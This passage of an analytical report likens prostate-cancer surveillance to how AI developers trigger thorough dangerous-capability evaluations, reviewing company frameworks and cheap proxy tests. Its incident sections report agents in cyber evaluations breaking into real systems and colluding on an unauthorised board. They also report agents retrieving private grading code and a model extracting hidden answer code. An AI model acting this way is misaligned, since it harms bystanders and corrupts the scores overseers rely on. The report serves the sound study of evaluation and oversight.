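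The ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, provides evidence that the disease progresses slowly. After 15 years, 2.1% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the monitoring group had died of prostate cancer, while the risk of death from other causes was 22% (summarised in Maffei and Moore, 2025, *Personalized risk-adapted models in prostate cancer during active surveillance using MRI*). The monitoring was lax by current standards, with PSA tests but no scheduled scans or repeat biopsies. However, Lodder and colleagues note that the cancer spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitored men, compared with 4.8% of those who had treatment. About a third of the men in the trial had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, so the figures for low-risk men alone may be better.

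### What the simulation could not test

The biggest weakness of the 2019 study is that it simulated patients with the same kind of model that it used to schedule their biopsies. Their PSA followed the type of curve the scheduling model assumed, and their hazard of progression depended on PSA velocity in the way that model assumed. The study re-estimated the scheduling model's coefficients from 750 men, so the results allow for sampling error, but they do not show what happens if the form of the model is wrong.

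The simulation also assumed that biopsies are always accurate. With the 76% sensitivity that Li and colleagues estimated for PRIAS, some progressions would be found only on a second or third biopsy. If misses are independent, this adds an average of $0.24/0.76 = 0.32$ of the interval between biopsies to the delay, which is about four months with yearly biopsies and nearly eight with biopsies every two years.

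The simulation also assumes that men never skip a biopsy, which may understate the method's advantage. Real men often do, and Tomer and colleagues suggest that a lighter schedule may improve attendance. If so, the yearly schedule's delay in finding progression would be longer in practice than in the simulation.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their model of the Canary programme, choosing each man's threshold so that the expected delay was at most 1.5 years. Men whose progression was detected had a median of two biopsies, including the one at entry, and a median delay of 1.42 years. On a yearly schedule, the medians were five biopsies and 0.50 years. On Canary's own schedule, they were four biopsies and 0.93 years.

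In this simulation, the method saved an average of 2.6 biopsies both for men who progressed and for men who did not, so the saving was no longer confined to men who never needed a biopsy. But the typical delay in finding progression was 17 months, longer than the limit Tomer and colleagues had used. The result supports the general trade-off between fewer biopsies and later detection, but it does not independently test the model's form, because Yang and colleagues also drew their patients from the model they had fitted.

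### Predictions outside PRIAS

A better check is to apply the model to real men from other programmes, as Tomer and colleagues did in 2020. They used a version fitted to 7,813 PRIAS patients, of whom 1,134 had progressed. This version used PSA, age and earlier biopsies, but not the rectal examination. They tested it on six cohorts from GAP3, an international database of surveillance programmes: Toronto, Johns Hopkins, Memorial Sloan Kettering, King's College London, the University of California San Francisco and a group of urology practices in Michigan.

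The model ranked patients moderately well everywhere, with an AUC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as in PRIAS.

The predicted risks had to be adjusted for other cohorts. Tomer and colleagues recalibrated the baseline hazard in all six, since these differed from PRIAS in which men they admitted and how they followed them up. Within five years, 35% of the men in PRIAS had progressed, compared with up to 50% elsewhere. Suppose the hazards are constant. A model calibrated to the 35% figure then predicts a risk of 10% after 1.2 years, but in a cohort where 50% progress, the true risk by that time is almost 16%. A doctor using the model to trigger biopsies at a 10% risk would therefore be triggering them at almost 16%.

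Recalibration corrects the overall level of risk but not the effect of PSA, which also differed between cohorts. Tomer and colleagues measured the average gap between a man's predicted risk and his actual outcome (1 for progression, 0 for none). The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 in cohorts where PSA had a similar effect to that in PRIAS, such as Johns Hopkins, and 0.2 to 0.3 in the others, including King's College and Michigan. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would have an average gap of 0.18 for men with a true risk of 10%. But the difference between cohorts suggests that some need their own PSA coefficients as well as their own baseline.

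Recalibration also requires biopsy results from the new programme, so a hospital must do a fair number of biopsies before it can safely use the model to decide which ones to skip. An AI developer with few confirmatory evaluations would likewise have little data for recalibration.

The 2020 study tested predictions rather than schedules, so it does not show how many biopsies the rule would have saved in these cohorts. De Vos and colleagues came closer with their later model, which includes MRI scans. For PRIAS patients at two points in surveillance, they estimated how many of every 1,000 biopsies a given threshold would have deferred and how many progressions it would have temporarily missed.

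| Threshold | Year 1.5: biopsies deferred | Year 1.5: progressions delayed | Year 4: biopsies deferred | Year 4: progressions delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 354 | 11 | 155 | 10 |
| 15% | 645 | 46 | 573 | 66 |

At the lower threshold, 1 in 32 deferred biopsies would have found progression at year 1.5, and 1 in 16 at year 4. These figures are better evidence than the simulations because they come from real patients, but they are probably optimistic because de Vos and colleagues had fitted the model to the same patients. De Vos and colleagues call for recalibration in each new cohort and for a prospective study before doctors rely on the model.

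### Clinical use and the arrival of MRI

A limited search up to late 2026 found no randomised trial comparing biopsy schedules from a joint model with fixed ones. The Swedish trial SAMS randomised men between two follow-up schedules, but its design was published in 2013, five years before Tomer and colleagues' first paper on the method. There is therefore no direct evidence that men on joint-model schedules have fewer biopsies in practice or do as well in the long run.

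Doctors can already use some of the tools. Tomer and colleagues put their 2020 model in a web application that compares the expected number of biopsies and the expected delay in finding progression under different schedules. They advise using it only after the standard biopsy at one year. The Canary programme has an online risk calculator. However, the programme's lead researcher, Matthew Cooperberg, stressed in Urology Times' *Active surveillance for prostate cancer can be individualized based on risk parameters* (2020) that the calculator would not determine whether a man should have a biopsy. But in 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that prostate cancer programmes were still not using personalised schedules.

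The closest example of routine use is STRATCANS, a simpler British system that sorts men into three risk groups, each with its own follow-up plan. In early results reported by Lodder and colleagues, 126 men needed 98 clinic visits and 73 MRI scans over a year, whereas the national guideline would have required 126 of each. This shows that a clinic can run a risk-based programme, but the comparison does not cover biopsies or delays in finding progression, and STRATCANS does not use a joint model.

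MRI has changed the standard against which a new schedule should be judged. In 2015 PRIAS dropped the rule that a short PSA doubling time leads to yearly biopsies, and it now advises yearly biopsies only if a scan shows progression. European guidelines recommend a biopsy every two to three years, or three to five in a decade, so a median of four is hardly a saving. Some programmes still do yearly biopsies, however. According to *Can We Omit Systematic Biopsies in Men with a Positive MRI*, a recent PRIAS study, nearly all programmes still schedule repeat biopsies, at intervals ranging from one to three years.

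Studies have also not settled whether a reassuring scan can replace a biopsy. *Risk-adapted active surveillance for prostate cancer* (Ahmad, Masood and Zarif, 2026) reviewed studies of MRI, blood markers and genetic tests published up to April 2025 and found only one randomised trial. That trial, ASIST, tested whether a scan before the first follow-up biopsy helps the doctor aim the needle. Two years later, repeat biopsies found higher-grade cancer in 9.9% of the men in the scan group and 23% of the others. But both groups had the full standard biopsy, so the trial did not test whether any men could safely skip it.

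One hospital left out routine biopsies and used scans, PSA and clinical changes to decide who needed one. Of its 672 patients, 71.8% were still under surveillance after five years. None had died of prostate cancer, but in eight the cancer had spread. Ahmad and colleagues point out that, without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether scheduled biopsies would have prevented any of those eight cases. They also cite a small study in which 110 men had very thorough biopsies after three years of surveillance. Six had progressed, and the samples aimed at suspicious areas on the scan missed all six.

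## What do thorough AI evaluations cost, and where do cheap tests already trigger them?

A thorough evaluation of an AI model can take from a few weeks to several months, and the parts that need people are the slowest. Automated tests often cost only a few dollars a run and are getting cheaper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used cheap tests to decide when to evaluate a model more thoroughly, much as PRIAS once used PSA doubling time to decide when to do a biopsy. But their rules rely on cut-offs and judgement, and none gives the probability that a model has crossed a threshold.

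### Money, people and time

AI developers seldom publish what their evaluations cost, so the most useful figures come from outside researchers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 automated runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Long agent tasks cost more but are still affordable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 on the institute's hardest simulated company network.

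Human uplift trials are much slower. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some had chatbots and others had only the internet, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks. Developers had released newer models by the time the results came out.

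Elicitation adds to the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required evaluators to test models without their safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from better tools, fine-tuning and expert prompts. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which may mean building a separate variant.

Anthropic aimed to finish this testing and reach a decision within about a month. OpenAI seems to have worked at a similar pace, taking 25 days to get from the warning about Astra to the confirmation. Outside review takes further time, and Anthropic now asks external reviewers of its risk assessments to comment within 30 days. According to *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (РБК, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a mandatory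 pause of 60 to 90 days after any developer trains a new frontier model.

The cost of automated testing, by contrast, is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $168 run would cost about $13 a year later. Evaluators will probably save less, because they have to test the newest model rather than the cheapest one that matches last year's score, and they need longer tasks as models improve. But the time of biologists and trial participants isn't getting cheaper nearly as fast, so rationing is most useful for tests that need people or laboratories.

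### Tests that cause harm

Unlike a biopsy, which can injure the patient, a cybersecurity evaluation can harm bystanders, because evaluators ask the model to attack computers and it may reach real ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in such an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

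Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

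Incidents like these can also make evaluation scores less reliable. OpenAI reported that on July 19, five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A score is hard to interpret if the model may have seen how evaluators calculate it.

Preventive measures also take compute and time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During such a pause, a developer can't run the confirmatory evaluation even if a risk model indicates that one is needed.

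Unlike a PSA test, an AI test can therefore be cheap and still carry a serious risk. A developer that wants to test every checkpoint needs proxy signals that are both cheap and safe to collect, and a test that gives an agent hacking tools isn't necessarily safe.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments published in September 2023, required a thorough assessment whenever effective compute had risen fourfold or three months had passed. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training computation, its effective compute is ten times higher.

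The policy also included a safety buffer, under which a test should give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold. A model at least that far below at one test would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below when the next test was due, after another fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one area were not designed to show this buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

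Versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, put a cheap preliminary assessment before the thorough one. Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. Either of two conditions was enough:

- Automated tests in relevant areas showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

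Anthropic measured the elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy asked for it. In the comprehensive assessment, evaluators had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as having reached it.

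The rule checks each condition separately, so a model that nearly meets both does not trigger an evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of better elicitation each carry a 10% risk of crossing the threshold, and that the two cumulative hazards add up. After 5.5 months and a 3.5-fold rise, neither condition is met, but the cumulative risk is over 17%. A trigger based on cumulative risk would close this gap by counting both kinds of progress together.

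#### Why three months became six

Anthropic says it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. The company had also completed one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation.

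This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on how much a rushed test misses. If crossings happen at random times and misses are independent, the average detection delay for an interval $L$ and a sensitivity $s$ is

$$\frac{L}{2} + L\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

A test every six months that catches 90% of crossings detects them 3.7 months late on average. A test every three months would have the same average delay even if it caught only 58%. The six-month interval is therefore better only if rushing greatly reduces sensitivity, or if misses are not independent. Dependent misses are plausible, since a team that lacks an elicitation technique in one round may still lack it in the next. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

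#### Risk Reports instead of a numerical trigger

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The current text does not include the numerical trigger. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, was still the newest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also produce one within 30 days if it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

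These deadlines are for publication, and testing may well be more frequent. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document with safety test results, when it releases a new model. But the policy no longer has a numerical threshold that triggers a new assessment when progress speeds up.

Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year at a baseline rate of progress and 81-fold at double that rate. The following figures are calculations from that example.

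| | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth in six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time to a fourfold rise | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

The fourfold rule would make no difference at the baseline rate, because the old six-month limit would come first. At the doubled rate, the rule would bring the assessment forward by more than two months. Under version 3.4, only Anthropic's own judgement that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous would bring the assessment forward.

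Anthropic has also become more cautious about assuming that capabilities will improve smoothly. In 2024, it considered the risk from the missing buffer minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

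In November Anthropic went further than its published schedule and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing and the pace of development. A compulsory pause after training would guarantee time for a confirmatory evaluation whatever the proxy signals showed, but it would not help detect when a model crosses a threshold in the middle of a long training run.

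### OpenAI's scores and Deep Dives

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests called Scalable Evaluations before it deploys a model with a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a Deep Dive. Deep Dives can include laboratory studies, evaluations by outside organisations and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

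OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. It also planned periodic Deep Dives to check that the automated tests were still valid. Any statistical trigger would need similar checks, because a developer that ran thorough tests only on high-scoring models would never learn how often low-scoring models had crossed a threshold.

The testing rules set no maximum time between Deep Dives. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may decide that no further action is necessary. Like other triggers based on a raw signal, this rule can therefore miss a dangerous model that scores low. The group can still request a Deep Dive, which offers some protection, but only if someone has a reason to be suspicious.

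In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. This document is more explicit about what the cheap tests can show. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. In medical terms, such a test is sensitive but not specific, which is useful in a proxy signal as long as low scores are reliable. OpenAI also discloses that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A developer that does this may apply unnecessary safeguards, but it doesn't have to wait for a conclusive test.

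#### What changed after Astra

The 2025 framework had no detailed safeguards for a model with Critical capability. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and until then the rule was to halt development of such a model. By August 18, when Constantin reported the rewrite, preliminary results had already suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Even a timely trigger is of limited use if the necessary safeguards don't exist yet, so the lead time has to cover preparing them as well as running the test.

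On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence on Astra as signs of growing risk. The company announced more secure research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

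By November, the controls covered a model's whole life, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These changes make the stage of development a trigger, alongside the test scores. They also make late detection less harmful, because a model that crosses a threshold in a sealed environment can do less damage in the following weeks than one that thousands of employees already use. Under the rule for setting κ from the relative harms, better containment justifies a higher risk threshold and fewer tests because it lowers the harm of a missed crossing. This holds only if the containment works, and the events of the summer give reason for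 caution about that.

### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind comes closer to asking about future risk. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2, from February 2025, replaced those intervals with regular testing using "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. The company can test more often or change the alert threshold if progress is too fast for its safety margin.

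An alert threshold has to give warning before the next round of tests, so it should be lower when that round is six months away than when it is one month away. A joint model similarly accounts for the time until a patient's next visit, but it calculates a probability, whereas Google DeepMind uses a safety margin.

In 2025, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity but had not reached the dangerous level. The company thought that later versions might reach that level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

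The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points between full assessments. Developers choose the trigger points and can base them on time, training computation, the stage of development or wider access to the model. If the light tests, monitoring or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, the developer should broaden the assessment or run a full one.

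In the Code, a trigger point starts the cheap test, whose result can lead to the expensive one. A developer could use a joint model to decide which results justify a full assessment. The Code also sets a time limit on reporting. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

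### The rules side by side

The last column gives the longest gap each rule allows. Anthropic's early limits applied to testing, while its current limit and the EU's apply to reports.

| Rule | Cheap signal | What prompts a closer look | Thorough assessment | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute | Fourfold rise | Full round of evaluations | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Automated tests, converted to effective compute | Fourfold rise | Comprehensive assessment | 6 months of elicitation gains |
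| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None specified | Judgement that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous | Risk Report or separate analysis | 6 months between reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Scalable Evaluations | Indicative threshold or a request from the advisory group | Deep Dive | None set |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 | Early warning evaluations | Alert threshold | Closer assessment and a response plan | "Regular" testing, no figure |
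| EU Code, 2025 | Lighter-touch evaluations | Worrying test results, monitoring or incidents | Full risk assessment | 6 months between report reviews for the most capable models |

None of the company rules gives a probability that a model has crossed a threshold since its last negative test. In version 2.2 of its rules, Anthropic asked for informal forecasts of how further training and elicitation would improve test results, and described the subject as an open research question. In its governance framework, OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from several kinds of risk. That probability also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work, so a model that has crossed a threshold may still be unlikely to cause harm.

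It is hard to tell how cautious a rule is if it doesn't state the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. A fourfold rise in effective compute might mean a 2% or a 30% chance of crossing it, depending on how close the last model was. Two developers with the same rule could therefore be taking very different risks, and neither could check afterwards whether its cut-off had been too high.

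The EU Code comes closest to filling this gap. It calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and the estimate can be a probability distribution. Such a distribution gives the probability that they will have such a model by any given date, which is much of what a cumulative-risk trigger needs. However, the Code doesn't require developers to update the forecast with each new test score or to use it to set the date of the next full assessment.

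## Which cheap signals could play the part of PSA?

AI developers have many cheap measurements that track what a model can do today, but there is much less evidence that any of them predicts what the next checkpoint will be able to do. Advance warning matters because a thorough evaluation takes weeks, and the developer may then need more time to build safeguards.

### What a signal needs

A proxy signal for AI needn't predict very well to match PSA, since the 2018 joint model ranked men only a little better than chance. PSA is still useful because it is cheap and repeatable, has a known noise level, correlates with the confirmatory result, and changes before the crossing or at least at the same time. An AI signal needs the same properties.

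Tests with few runs are noisy. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier one had completed it in 3. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test), so ten runs of this simulation could not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The improvement was probably real, though, because the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

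Repeating a measurement doesn't remove every error. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. More runs would make the average more precise, but it would still measure the wrong quantity, just as more blood tests don't help if harmless enlargement of the prostate keeps a man's PSA high.

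In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe how to check whether the cases with known outcomes represent the rest, whether a proxy tracks individual cases, whether it leads to the same decision as the real outcome, and whether its relation to that outcome holds in new settings. They built these checks for Meta's products and rejected every candidate proxy in two of six applications. Their most useful lesson for AI is that an analyst can correct a proxy that is biased or badly calibrated, but not one that ranks cases badly.

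### Estimating a score and predicting a crossing

Suppose that checkpoint $j$ scores $x_j$ on the cheap test and would score $y_j$ on the confirmatory evaluation, and that the capability threshold is $y^*$. Most work on cheap testing estimates $y_j$ from $x_j$, for the same checkpoint. A warning is an estimate of

$$P(y_{j+h} \ge y^* \mid x_1, \dots, x_j),$$

the probability that a checkpoint $h$ steps later will be over the threshold.

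Estimating $y_j$ is a weaker achievement because the model already exists, and any change in its abilities can affect both tests at once. The estimate is still useful for a cumulative-risk trigger, which depends on whether the crossing has already happened. A signal that jumps at the crossing can quickly prompt the confirmatory evaluation, but the developer is unprotected while that evaluation runs.

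If progress is steady, a series of estimates can serve as a forecast, and the joint model uses PSA velocity in much the same way. For example, scores of 40, 44 and 48 at successive checkpoints suggest that the score will reach a threshold of 60 in three more checkpoints. If the next checkpoint scores 65, the forecast was wrong even though every estimate was correct.

### Training loss and effective compute

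Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers already record it during training, so collecting it takes no extra work. They can estimate effective compute even earlier, before the run starts. Anthropic's old fourfold rule used effective compute, and Pachocki suggests comparing models by perplexity, which is a simple transformation of training loss.

Neither loss nor compute is specific to any dangerous ability, and both often predict performance on a given task poorly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict large models' task performance from that of smaller ones. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental setting could alter the trend completely.

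Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after the model has learned to predict text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model got further through a simulated attack when it could use more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The model's training loss was the same however many tokens it could use, so it could not have predicted the difference.

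### Small sets of test questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent work on cheap testing. It uses 100 short questions to predict a model's score on an agentic benchmark, which requires the model to complete long tasks with tools, such as fixing a bug in a large body of code.

The questions come from 19 existing benchmarks of reasoning, planning, coding and other skills, which together hold nearly 60,000 items. Song and colleagues gave these benchmarks to 14 models whose agentic scores they knew. For each item $i$, they calculated $|\rho_i|$, the strength of the rank correlation between the models' scores on that item and their scores on the agentic benchmark. They then chose two groups of items:

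- The local group has the highest values of $|\rho_i|$.
- The global group has the highest values of $h_i \times |\rho_i|$. The leverage $h_i$ measures how much an item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores, which they find by singular value decomposition.

A linear regression on each group gives a prediction, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_L + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_G.$$

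Song and colleagues choose the items before fitting the regression because, with so few models and so many items, choosing them during fitting will pick up coincidences. They tried choosing items during fitting with the lasso, a standard method that sets most coefficients to zero. On the agentic benchmark GAIA, the lasso's average error was 0.02 percentage points for the models used to fit it, but 8.62 points for a model left out. PACE's errors were 4.58 and 5.77 points, respectively. Song and colleagues also resampled the agentic tasks many times to account for the uncertainty in a score based on a few hundred tasks. This reduced the average error over the four benchmarks from 4.57 to 3.80 points.

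The table shows the results when each model in turn was left out. The last column is the cost per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied by the number of tasks.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order | Cost of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% | $63 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% | $595 |
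| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% | $193 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% | $421 |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% | |

Most of the short questions cost less than two cents each. An evaluator would have to spend about 100 times as much to get equally good predictions by running a random sample of the agentic tasks.

An average error of 3.8 points is small for comparing products, but it matters more near a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate must be about six points below the threshold before the developer can be 90% confident that the true score is below it. SWE-bench Verified has the lowest error in the table, but this is less impressive than it looks. It has the weakest rank correlation of the four, probably because the 14 models score so close together that any sensible guess would be nearly right.

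More questions would help only a little. The average error was 4.02 points with 25 questions and 3.30 with 400. The limit is the small number of models with known agentic scores, and a developer who had run only a handful of confirmatory evaluations would have even fewer.

Some of the chosen questions have no obvious connection to the task. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only bug fixes, but 63 of the 100 items chosen for it are visual puzzles or questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle direct coding questions, so those no longer separated strong models from weaker ones. Choosing items this way is legitimate for prediction, but a model could get better at visual puzzles without getting better at fixing bugs.

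#### PACE as a gate

Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor checkpoints during training and to run full evaluations only on models that are likely to be competitive. A safety team could use the pairwise version to check whether a new checkpoint is stronger than the last one whose confirmatory evaluation was negative. At 84% accuracy, it would get about one comparison in six wrong, and presumably more when the two models are close. The kind of mistake that makes a product team overlook a good model could lead a safety team to skip the evaluation of a dangerous one.

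The four target benchmarks also measure general usefulness, and none measures a dangerous capability. A full run costs at most a few hundred dollars by the estimates above, so the benchmarks are cheap enough to be proxy signals themselves, which makes PACE a proxy for a proxy. Nobody has shown that PACE can predict the result of an uplift trial or a Deep Dive.

Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow if a new model differs from those in the calibration set, for instance in architecture or training method, and they advise refreshing the set periodically. Their own test was fairly easy because many of the models they left out had close relatives in the calibration set. When they left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the set still included Opus 4.5. They also predicted older models' results from newer ones, which a developer at the frontier can't do.

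*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods that predict a benchmark score from a subset of its questions. Accuracy fell sharply when the new model was better than those in the calibration set, which is the kind of model a developer needs to test. For such models, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample of questions.

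### General capability indices

An index combines many benchmarks into one number, which reduces the noise from any single test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyberattack ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy, which is a reason to expect a general index to carry information about danger.

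But a general index can fail to reveal that a model is unusually strong in one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The jump would have shown up in the index as soon as someone tested Mythos Preview, while a developer who extended the trend line would have expected that level of ability about seven months later than it arrived.

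AISI had similar trouble with its own trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

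### Easier versions of the dangerous task

Evaluators can also test parts of the dangerous task. AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding flaws in a website. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. No model could complete the expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them and also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. The scores on narrow tasks had therefore begun to rise up to a year before any model completed that range, though evaluators could not have predicted the date from those scores.

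The two kinds of test can disagree about the same model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed like the best models of four months earlier on narrow tasks, but like one from seven months earlier on The Last Ones, a range that tests complete attacks. Its results on narrow tasks alone would have overstated its progress on complete attacks by about three months. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

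Narrow tasks aren't necessarily cheaper to run, either. Running Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task for the tasks it solved reliably, so a suite of 70 tasks would cost roughly $1,060. One run on a range cost about $85, so ten would cost about $850.

Partial credit on a range may be a better signal. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If evaluators had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 and every earlier model would have scored zero.

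### How suddenly do abilities appear?

An older dispute is about that contrast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as some arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

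Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness often comes from how researchers score the task. If an answer counts only when all of its $k$ parts are right, and the model gets each part right with probability $p$, its score is $p^k$. Steady progress in $p$ produces a sudden rise in the score. They found that more than 92% of apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

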